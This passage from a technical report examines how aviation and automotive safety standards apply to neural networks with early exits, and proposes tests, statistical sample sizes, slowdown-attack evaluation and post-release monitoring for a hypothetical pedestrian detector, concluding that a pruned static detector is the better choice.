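EASA does not currently accept online learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use. Objective LM-02 of the *Concept Paper* requires the applicant to confirm that the system can't do this. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes a similar distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI, and plans to approve learned systems first. The draft of ED-324 covers only "non-adaptive" machine learning.

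In the aviation texts, adaptive systems change through learning during operation. Researchers also call networks with early exits adaptive, but a network with early exits and a fixed threshold doesn't learn during operation. Its path depends on the image, and the same image always takes the same path. The exclusion of online learning therefore doesn't apply to it.

Some of the methods described earlier are harder to classify. Bajpai and Hanawal's method keeps the weights fixed but learns a better exit threshold during use. The same image can therefore get different answers on different days, so an authority would have good reason to treat this as online learning. Daghero and colleagues' controller may also count as online learning, because it switches small classifiers on and off as the mix of inputs changes.

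SlackDrive's controller is closer to ordinary control software, since it only chooses among budgets the developer has already measured. But its output depends on the computer's load as well as the image, so tests have to cover both.

### What EASA's objectives mean for early exits

The *Concept Paper*'s LM objectives cover training and checking the model, and its IMP objectives cover implementing the model on the aircraft's hardware. None of them mentions early exits or conditional execution. The closest is LM-01, under which the applicant describes the model's architecture, including any sub-models.

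| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| LM-06 | Document optimisations made after training, such as pruning, and assess their effect on the model's behaviour |
| LM-12 | Verify that the model is stable under disturbances such as sensor noise |
| LM-13 | Verify that it is robust in adverse conditions, such as snow and fog, and on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs |
| IMP-01 | Set requirements for the implementation, including latency, WCET and memory |
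| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion or optimisation after training and check its effect on behaviour and performance |
| IMP-11 | Test the requirements on the target hardware and with the real sensor interfaces |

#### Running time

IMP-01 does not set a time limit, because the limit depends on the aircraft system. The applicant sets the limit, and IMP-11 then requires tests against it. If the limit were 21 ms, the hypothetical pedestrian detector would fail, because its full path takes 22 ms.

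The guidance on hardware is less complete. Aviation authorities have published AC 20-193 and AMC 20-193 for multi-core processors. According to *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors*, these documents address the predictability of such processors, whose cores share resources. EASA acknowledges that GPUs need separate guidance because of their complex interference and "non-deterministic pipelining". A developer who wants to run an adaptive network on a GPU must therefore state a worst-case execution time (WCET) but has no settled method for proving it.

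#### Added errors

LM-06 applies only to optimisations made after training, so whether it covers an early exit seems to depend on when the developer adds it. A developer who attaches exits to a finished network, or later lowers the threshold to save energy, should assess the effect, because either change can alter the network's answers. Similarly, under IMP-04, if an optimisation made during implementation changes the model's behaviour, the developer has to return to the learning process and verify the model again.

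If the developer instead trains the exits and the main network together, the adaptive network is the trained model. Other objectives still require it to meet its performance requirements, but LM-06 no longer requires a comparison with the full network. This is acceptable if the performance requirements limit the errors that matter. If they limit only average accuracy, the pedestrian detector could pass without anyone having to measure how many hidden pedestrians it misses that the full network would detect.

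LM-04 also calls for a quantifiable limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data. EASA concedes that theoretical limits for large networks are often too loose to be useful, and suggests calculating the limit from a large separate test set instead. Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier for the pedestrian detector, gives such a limit, but only for the average error.

#### Slowdown attacks

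LM-12 covers how disturbances affect the model's output. If noise sends an image through the full path but leaves its label unchanged, the model would still pass a test of the output alone. LM-13 is broader because its adversarial tests cover anything that may affect the "expected behaviour". A developer who has set a time limit under IMP-01 can reasonably count a late answer as unexpected behaviour, and should then search for slow inputs as well as misclassified ones.

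Other aviation texts are less useful against these attacks. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that the FAA wants applicants to measure, including precision, expected error and sensitivity (how much the output changes when the input changes slightly). Running time is not among the six. The first issue of ED-324 leaves out information security, which EUROCAE plans to cover in a separate report.

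#### Which layers the tests have run

Aviation engineers normally check how much of a program's code their tests have run. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that engineers learn almost nothing from this check on a neural network, because every input uses all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage.

In a network with early exits, however, an image that takes the first exit never reaches the later layers, so a set of easy images could leave most of the network untested. Measuring coverage is therefore informative again, at least for networks with few paths. A developer can easily test both paths of the pedestrian detector, but not every path of a network with many independent gates.

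The *Concept Paper* requires tests to cover all pairs of operating conditions, such as rain at night, but it doesn't require every path through the network to run under each pair. A developer could meet the pair requirement as written with rainy night images that all exit the network early, leaving the later layers untested in those conditions.

Another objective, RU-03, requires developers who buy a finished model to analyse the functions they don't use and prepare to deactivate them. If the model has early exits that the aircraft doesn't need, removing them is better than raising the exit threshold above 1, which would leave the exit branches running.

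#### Which functions may use machine learning

Aviation authorities grade software and hardware from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophic failure, to E, where an error has no effect on safety. For now, EASA limits networks trained on labelled data to level C or below, and the draft of ED-324 sets the same limit for airborne systems. These limits apply to both static and adaptive networks.

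The FAA has started even lower, at level D. Its early test case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The FAA and Collins agreed on the evidence for it in a project-specific document.

### Three standards for cars

The main standards for cars cover different causes of failure. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken memory chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate without any malfunction, such as a camera system that can't recognise a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2024, introduction).

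A wrong early exit falls under ISO 21448 because the detector follows its stopping rule correctly, but the exit can't recognise a half-hidden pedestrian. It is harder to tell which standard covers a full path that finishes late, because the same delay can have several causes. The table gives a reasonable classification for the invented detector.

| What happens | Cause | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
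| The early exit confidently misses a hidden pedestrian | The network isn't good enough at that exit | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |
| The full path exceeds a specified limit of 21 ms | An error in the design or timing analysis | ISO 26262 |
| The full path is late because the specification gave only an average time | An inadequate specification | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |
| A hardware fault slows the processor | A malfunction | ISO 26262 |
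| A poster keeps the exit's confidence below the threshold | An attack | ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity |

If separate teams handle these standards, each may assume that another is responsible for the delay. The team that tests recognition may see only correct answers, while the team that checks timing may time the network only on typical images and never force it to take the full path. A team that changes the exit threshold to solve its own problem can make the other team's problem worse.

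Developers can address these issues together under ISO/PAS 8800, because it covers both inadequate outputs and faults in AI components. It requires an assurance argument, which is a structured case, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. ISO states that the document does not focus on the details of specific AI methods, and none of its headings mentions dynamic or conditional execution.

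Two general requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 are still useful for adaptive networks. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for BSI, the British standards body, lists both. Developers have to assess how differences between the development computer and the target hardware could affect safety. They also have to report known weaknesses, and the inputs on which they occur, to the people responsible for the larger system. For example, if an early exit is unreliable on hidden pedestrians, they have to tell the designers of the braking system.

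The example is a detector for stop signs. When a sign is on the car's path and within 80 m, the detector must detect it correctly in 95 percent of frames. At 15 m/s and 30 frames per second, a car covers that distance in 160 frames, so the detector could miss the sign in 8 of them and still meet the requirement. Scattered misses would do little harm, because the detector could still find the sign in many other frames.

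Early exits could concentrate the misses on the same signs. A tree branch that hides part of a sign hides it in frame after frame, and the exit may give the same confident wrong answer each time. If the required 95 percent is an average over all signs, and each sign appears in the same number of frames, the detector could miss one sign in 20 in every frame and still pass.

Hawkins reduces this risk by also requiring good performance across a range of conditions, including rain, fog, glare and signs that are up to half covered. The listed levels of these conditions give 1,728 combinations, and the data should represent every combination that can really occur. A developer could use the same list to find the conditions in which the early exit fails. But the performance measure is an average that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, so it could still hide a weak exit.

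The example's three safety requirements for the detector set no time limit, although the 80 m distance is meant to leave the car enough room to stop. An adaptive detector could therefore meet all three requirements in a test on stored images and still produce its results too late on the road. Hawkins assumes that other work covers faults in the hardware and software that run the network.

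## What tests should the savings pass before deployment?

A developer should accept the savings only if the full path meets every deadline, early stopping adds almost no errors on hazardous inputs, and no smaller static network saves as much. The ten steps below test these conditions. Steps marked as inferences are based on results described earlier rather than on a standard or published recommendation.

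| Step | Status | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the hazards and limits in advance | Established practice | Limits that someone loosens to fit the results |
| 2. Compare with the full network and a smaller static one | Published recommendation for the full network, inference for the smaller one | Savings that a static network could provide with a constant running time |
| 3. Count added errors by exit and hazard group | Published recommendation for counting changed answers, inference for the groups | Missed pedestrians that average accuracy hides |
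| 4. Force every input down each path | Inference from coverage tests of ordinary software | Layers that the tests never ran, or a full path that is too slow |
| 5. Measure energy, tail latency and missed deadlines on the target hardware under load | Established practice | Savings that exist only in operation counts |
| 6. Repeat under distribution shift | Established practice | A threshold that works only in the conditions used to choose it |
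| 7. Search for costly inputs | Published recommendation | Slowdown attacks and rare slow scenes |
| 8. Test the fallback | Established practice | A fallback that starts too late or too easily |
| 9. Run closed-loop tests | Established practice | Errors and delays that grow as the car moves |
| 10. Run the system in the background before it takes control | Established practice | Problems on real roads that the test data lacked |

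Forcing every frame down the full path takes hours, while collecting thousands of hazardous encounters can take months. A developer can therefore run the full-path test first and stop if the network fails it.

### Setting limits before testing

*Minimizing Execution Duration in the Presence of Learning-Enabled Components* (Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues, 2020) treats safety as a hard constraint and optimises speed within it. In its model, a computation has several stages, each with several possible implementations. The system chooses the fastest combination that reaches a required total quality even in the worst case. The same rule applied to energy would reject any saving, however large, that lets worst-case quality fall below the required level.

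The method needs a guaranteed minimum quality for each learned component, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the tools for establishing one still have to be developed. For a neural network, a developer has to use a statistical limit instead. Reasonable limits for the invented pedestrian detector would be:

- The pipeline finishes every frame within 33 ms.
- Early stopping adds an error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters with a hidden pedestrian.
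- The detector uses less energy than the best static detector of equal accuracy.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an example. A carmaker would derive its own from the risk it accepts for the whole vehicle and how often such encounters occur.

Writing down the criteria first also prevents selective reporting. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) recorded three predictions before comparing converted networks with their originals. One prediction held for two of the four image networks and failed for the other two. Someone who chose the criteria afterwards could have reported only the two successes.

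### Counting changed answers

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all inputs that an old model classifies correctly and its replacement gets wrong. If the full network counts as the old model and the adaptive one as its replacement, this rate is the share of inputs on which the adaptive network introduces an error.

Rane's results show why comparing accuracy is not enough. Converting ResNet-50 to 8-bit numbers with one common tool lowered its accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points on 7,854 images. But the conversion corrected 102 errors, introduced 114, and replaced one wrong answer with another in about 100 more cases, so 4.07 percent of the answers changed in total. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compressed language models can similarly change 5 percent or more of their answers while their accuracy changes by 2 percent or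 less.

The developer also has to test the exact file that will run in the car. When Rane repeated the same conversion with a different sample of calibration images, the two converted networks disagreed on 3.44 percent of the test images. In an adaptive network, the small numerical changes from conversion can also push an exit's confidence across the threshold and send the image down a different path.

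Testing on a small set of difficult images can quickly reveal conversion problems. Rane picked the 200 images on which the original network's two highest probabilities were closest. Forty converted networks changed at least 0.5 percent of the answers on the main test set, and each of them also changed at least one answer on these 200 images. A developer could add frames whose exit confidence is close to the threshold. This check would still miss confident mistakes, so it can't replace a test on hazardous frames.

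#### Why both networks should process the same frames

Testing the full and adaptive detectors on the same frames makes a real difference between them easier to detect. Suppose a developer tests each detector on a different set of 100 frames with hidden pedestrians, and the full detector misses 5 while the adaptive one misses 15. If the detectors were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 3 percent of the time. Now suppose both detectors process the same 100 frames, and the adaptive one misses the same 5 plus 10 more. The full detector is right in all 10 frames where they disagree. If the detectors were equally good, a result this one-sided would occur only 0.2 percent of the time.

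Paired testing also reduces labelling, because only frames on which the two networks disagree can contain an added error. Testers still have to count the hazardous encounters in the recordings to calculate an error rate. Pedestrians that both networks miss don't show up as disagreements, so finding them requires a separate, fully labelled test.

For a network with early exits, one run through the full path produces the answers from every exit and the final layer. The developer can then calculate the added errors for each exit and threshold without running the network again. If one exit causes most of the added errors, removing it may be better than raising the threshold for all exits.

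### How many hazardous cases are enough?

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes zero-failure testing as a well-established technique. Suppose a network adds errors at a true rate p. The probability of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show that added errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 hazardous cases, a developer needs to test about 30,000 such cases and find no added errors. If any occur, the developer needs to test more cases.

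| Limit on added errors | Cases needed with none | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The developer has to choose a column before the test. Adding cases after each failure until the result looks acceptable would weaken the guarantee.

A network can meet the limit and still fail this test. If its true rate of added errors is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 cases without one. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74 percent. A network that barely meets the limit is therefore likely to need a larger test.

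#### Frames are not independent cases

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show that whether a test is conclusive can depend heavily on what counts as a case. They tested car detectors that use LiDAR, a laser scanner, on two public driving datasets. They set thresholds for rejecting uncertain detections and checked whether these kept the share of wrong detections within a limit when conditions changed. Of 240 tests, 168 were conclusive when they counted every frame as a case, but only 5 were when they counted each continuous recording as one case.

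The sample size should be the number of recordings, not frames, unless the developer can show that the frames are independent, because successive frames show the same objects from nearly the same position. Choosing a threshold for a 1 percent limit requires at least 299 recordings, and testing it requires another 368 under the stricter error probability that Patel and Jung use. The two validation sets contain 150 and 45 recordings, too few for either step.

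A pedestrian who is partly hidden for one second appears in 30 frames of the hypothetical car's video, but those frames all show one encounter. A test with 30,000 such frames would therefore cover only 1,000 encounters. Even if the test found no added errors, it would only support an upper limit of 0.3 percent on the rate of added errors, which is 30 times the intended limit.

A car that meets one hidden pedestrian every 100 km would have to drive 3 million km to meet 30,000. ISO 21448 uses the same mathematics for distance. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the distance a car must drive without a hazardous event is −ln(α) divided by the acceptable rate, where α is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. The route has to include the relevant hazards, since 3 million km on empty motorways would provide little evidence about hidden pedestrians.

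The developer can search existing recordings for hazardous encounters or stage them on a test track. Neither method distorts the error rate among hazardous encounters, as long as the encounters selected are representative and their selection doesn't depend on the networks' answers. Evidence from other operating areas helps less. In a numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios in one area replace only about 120 in another.

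### What simulation can replace

A simulator can produce 30,000 hidden pedestrians in a short time, but they count as evidence about real roads only if the network makes the same mistakes on simulated and real images. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, warn that treating simulator results as real ones can be misleading. Their method instead runs some scenarios both in reality and in simulation and measures how closely the results agree. With n paired scenarios and k additional simulated ones, the variance of the estimated average is

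( Var(F) / n ) × ( 1 − ρ² k/(k + n) )

where F is the real-world measurement and ρ is its correlation with the simulated one. If k is very large and ρ is 0.9, the variance falls by 81 percent, so the developer needs only about a fifth as many real tests for the same precision. If ρ is 0.5, the developer still needs three quarters of them.

Luo and colleagues designed the method for averages and say that developers also have to test rare extremes and known failures. The method therefore can't reduce the 30,000 cases much. If no real case contains an added error, the developer can't calculate how well added errors in the simulator correlate with real ones.

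Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for proving that they are rare. A developer can vary the van's position, the light and the pedestrian's clothing until the early exit makes a mistake, and then stage the same scene with a real camera. If the mistake occurs there too, that one real test shows that the failure is not just an artifact of the simulation.

### Testing every path and measuring the hardware

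Setting the threshold to 0 makes every input leave at the first exit, just as setting it above 1 forces every input through the full path. If each exit has its own threshold, the developer can also force inputs to leave at a particular later exit. Running all hazardous frames through every path shows how each exit performs on images it would normally send to later layers. This matters because a dirty lens, an attack or a time limit may make the network use that exit's answer after deployment.

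A network with many independent gates has too many paths to test each one. A developer can instead force each gate open and closed, test all pairs of gates, and time the longest path. These tests could still miss an error that occurs only with a particular combination of three or more gates.

The developer should run the timing tests on the car's own computer under full load and report the 50th, 95th and 99th percentile times, the longest time and the share of missed deadlines. The developer should also measure the whole device's energy use over the full interval between frames, because idle power can cancel part of the saving.

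Tests should also measure speed and quality together, for example with the score in *SlackDrive*, which gives late plans no credit. Because this score is an average, the developer should calculate it separately for hazardous scenes.

### How to report a slowdown

In their September 2026 survey of slowdown attacks, Gu and colleagues recommend rules that make timing results comparable. The rules apply equally to scenes that are slow to process without an attacker.

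**Matched baselines.** Testers should compare an altered image with its unaltered version, using the same hardware and settings. If the attacker creates an input from scratch, testers should compare it with a set of ordinary inputs chosen in advance. They should not use the running time under attack to choose the baseline, since the attack would then affect both sides of the comparison. Testers should also report whether the baseline is an average or a slow case. For the invented detector, 22 ms is 1.8 times the normal mean but no longer than an ordinary difficult frame takes.

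The test samples should be independent. Timing one poster 1,000 times measures how much the computer's speed varies, but not how 1,000 different posters would affect the detector.

One test should measure the absolute increase in missed deadlines under attack. If an attack makes every frame take the full path, the invented detector's share of late frames rises from 30 to 100 percent, an increase of 70 percentage points. A ratio would be a poor measure because a well-designed system normally misses almost no deadlines, and if the normal rate is zero, the ratio is undefined.

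Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the longest run of missed deadlines and how late the results were, because late frames in a row are more dangerous than scattered ones.

**Recovery time.** If the invented car never drops a frame, its results are about 100 ms behind after a five-second attack. The pipeline then takes 24.2 ms per frame on average, and a new frame arrives every 33.3 ms, so the car catches up by about 9 ms per frame. Clearing the backlog takes 11 frames, or just over a quarter of a second, and would take longer on a busier computer.

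The survey also asks researchers to state what the attacker knew and controlled, which defences were active, and what happened to the whole system.

### Searching for costly inputs

Ordinary test images may not show how much an adaptive network can slow down. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DeepPerform*, therefore trained a neural network to generate costly ones. It takes an ordinary image and calculates a small change to it. During training, a second network tries to distinguish altered images from originals. The generator learns to make changes that are small, hard for the second network to detect, and costly for the network under test. The cost estimate is

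g(x) = Σ Wᵢ × 1(Bᵢ(x) > τᵢ)

where Wᵢ is the number of operations in block i, and the second factor is 1 if input x activates that block and 0 otherwise.

Once trained, DeepPerform generates a test image in less than 0.01 seconds. ILFO, the earlier attack on layer skipping, takes 28 to 177 seconds per image. Because training DeepPerform also takes time, ILFO is faster overall for fewer than about 200 images.

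Chen and colleagues tested five combinations of network and image collection on a Jetson TX2. The generated images increased the number of operations by 31 to 228 percent on average, and by up to 552 percent for a single image. For the network with the 228 percent increase, running time on the GPU rose by only 72 to 76 percent and energy by 88 to 92 percent. On the CPU cores, running time more than tripled.

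This search can't replace the path tests. Starting from 100 images, it activated only 37 to 41 percent of the blocks in BlockDrop, one of the layer-skipping networks. Its estimate of computation also counts only the network's own blocks, so it would not guide the search towards images that slow down non-maximum suppression or tracking, which need separate searches.

Retraining on images that trigger extra computation may not solve the problem. In one case, it reduced the extra operations from 228 to 39 percent but cut accuracy from 94.5 to 18.8 percent. A network with early exits is better protected if its full path meets the deadline.

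### Repeating the tests in other conditions

ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate how a system responds to conditions that can trigger hazardous behaviour, such as rain. When Patel and Jung used thresholds chosen in clear weather in rain, wrong detections exceeded a 10 percent limit when counted by frame. A standard measure of how well the uncertainty score separated right from wrong detections did not get worse, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the problem.

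Some thresholds met a stricter 1 percent limit after the change, but only by rejecting at least 71 percent of the correct detections. An early exit can pass a test in a similar way. If almost no frames exit early in snow, the early exit adds almost no errors but also saves almost no energy. Each result should therefore include the share of frames that exited early.

If the threshold fails in one condition, Patel and Jung suggest that the developer choose a stricter threshold for that condition, use one threshold that works in all conditions, or not use the system there. A separate threshold for rain requires a reliable way to detect rain. If there are too few data to decide, they suggest treating the condition as untested.

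If the threshold can change during use, as in Bajpai and Hanawal's method, the tests have to cover every value it can take.

### From the fallback to the road

Engineers can test the fallback by delaying, freezing or deleting the network's output, first for one frame and then for many in a row. They should measure how long the car takes to begin its safe response and whether it completes that response in time. They should also count how often difficult but ordinary scenes trigger the fallback, since unnecessary braking is dangerous too.

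Closed-loop tests should include hidden pedestrians and a network that stops computing when it is confident, which the driving studies described earlier did not test. The static and adaptive systems should start from the same situations. Once their commands differ, the cars receive different images, so the developer has to compare collisions, smallest distances and sudden braking instead of individual frames. After 300 independent runs without a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate is still 1 percent.

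The adaptive system can then run in the background while the full network controls the car, a setup often called shadow mode. For a network with early exits, this takes little extra computation. The car runs the full path on every frame, acts on the final layer's answer and records the early exit's answer. If 1,000 cars each drive 30 km a day, they cover the 3 million km in 100 days. But the recorded answers can't show how the car would have behaved if it had acted on them.

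Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that a decision is easier to judge when it didn't affect the car, because what happens next can show whether it was right. Once the system can brake, a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Engineers then have to simulate what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, and the answer depends on the simulation.

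After the background trial, the developer can release the system in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe starting with a small fleet of cars and adding more as safe operation supports a stronger safety claim.

### The decision on the pedestrian detector

The pedestrian detector fails two of its three limits.

| Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame within 33 ms | 30 percent of frames take 34 ms | Fail |
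| Added errors on hidden pedestrians below 1 in 10,000 | 10 in 100 | Fail |
| Less energy than the best static detector | 12.2 ms on average instead of 20 ms, energy not measured | Undecided |

Although the sample behind the second result is small, 10 added errors in 100 independent encounters mean a true rate of more than 5 percent, even allowing for chance, which is over 500 times the limit.

The detector would save little if it ran only in low-risk conditions. It could run while the car is stationary, when a late or wrong answer does less harm, but the car would have to switch to the static detector before moving. If the car is stationary 20 percent of the time, the mean time per frame would fall only from 20 to 18.4 ms.

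The developer should therefore reject this version and redesign it, starting with the static network. Suppose pruning produces an equally accurate static detector that takes 15 ms. The car can use this detector once the detector passes its own tests. The developer can then add a simpler exit that takes 1 ms. If pruning shortens all layers equally, easy frames take 5.5 ms and the full path takes 16 ms. The whole pipeline then needs at most 28 ms, leaving 5 ms to spare.

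Suppose 40 percent of frames still stop early with a threshold above 0.97. The mean time per frame is then 0.4 × 5.5 + 0.6 × 16 = 11.8 ms, 21 percent less than for the pruned static detector. The stricter threshold would have prevented all 10 added errors in the first test, but the developer used those frames to choose the threshold, so they can't be evidence for it. The early exit should run only in the background until it has handled 30,000 new encounters without adding an error.

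### Monitoring after release

Each car should record which exit its network used, the network's confidence, the running time, the energy used, the weather and the software version. The log should list missed pedestrians separately from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad found that analysts working from records without such detail can make dangerously optimistic claims, even when they try to be cautious.

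Exit rates and late frames don't reveal confident mistakes, so the car also needs audits. On a random 1 percent of the frames that stop early, the car can use the early answer, then run the remaining layers and compare the two results. For the redesigned detector, this adds only about 0.04 ms to the mean time. The comparison estimates the consistency risk that Jazbec and colleagues define, and it doesn't require labels. Audits can't find pedestrians whom both the exit and the final layer miss.

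The table gives possible triggers for returning to full computation. They are inferences, and the developer should set the exact values before release.

| What the monitor finds | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Many more early exits than in tests under similar conditions | Confident mistakes on unfamiliar images | Run the full path |
| Many fewer early exits | Difficult scenes, a dirty lens or an attack | Run the full path and inspect the recordings |
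| An exit misses a pedestrian whom the final layer detects | Added error | Run the full path in those conditions until engineers have reviewed the case |
| Snow or another untested condition | No evidence for the threshold | Run the full path |
| New weights, conversion software or hardware | Changed answers or running times | Run the full path until the tests have been repeated |
| Late frames | Overheating or competing programs | Slow the car or start the fallback |

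More computation would delay late frames further, so they need a different response. For the other triggers, returning to the full path is safe only if that path meets the deadline.

### When testing costs more than it saves

For a car, such a programme often costs more than the saved energy is worth. The redesigned detector saves 3.2 ms per frame compared with the pruned static one. If its processor draws an extra 30 watts while working, the average saving at 30 frames a second is 2.9 watts. An electric car that uses 15 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per 100 km and averages 50 km/h draws 7,500 watts, so the exit reduces its consumption by about 0.04 percent.

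In a year with 400 hours of driving, the exit saves 1.2 kWh, worth about 35 cents at 30 cents per kWh. A fleet of 10,000 cars would save $3,500 a year, less than the search for hazardous encounters would cost. Ten million cars would save $3.5 million a year, but the developer would have to repeat many of the tests after each major update.

The exit doesn't let the carmaker install a cheaper processor either, because the processor must still finish the full path on time. The time saved on easy frames is useful only for work that can wait when a difficult frame arrives.

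Both the static and adaptive detectors need timing, bad-weather and closed-loop tests. The adaptive version also needs the paired comparison on hazardous encounters, the path tests, the search for inputs that require heavy computation, and the audits. These additional tests are easier to justify for a small battery-powered device in which inference uses much of the energy and a mistake does little harm. For the fleet of 10,000 cars, the developer should use the pruned static detector instead of the adaptive one.
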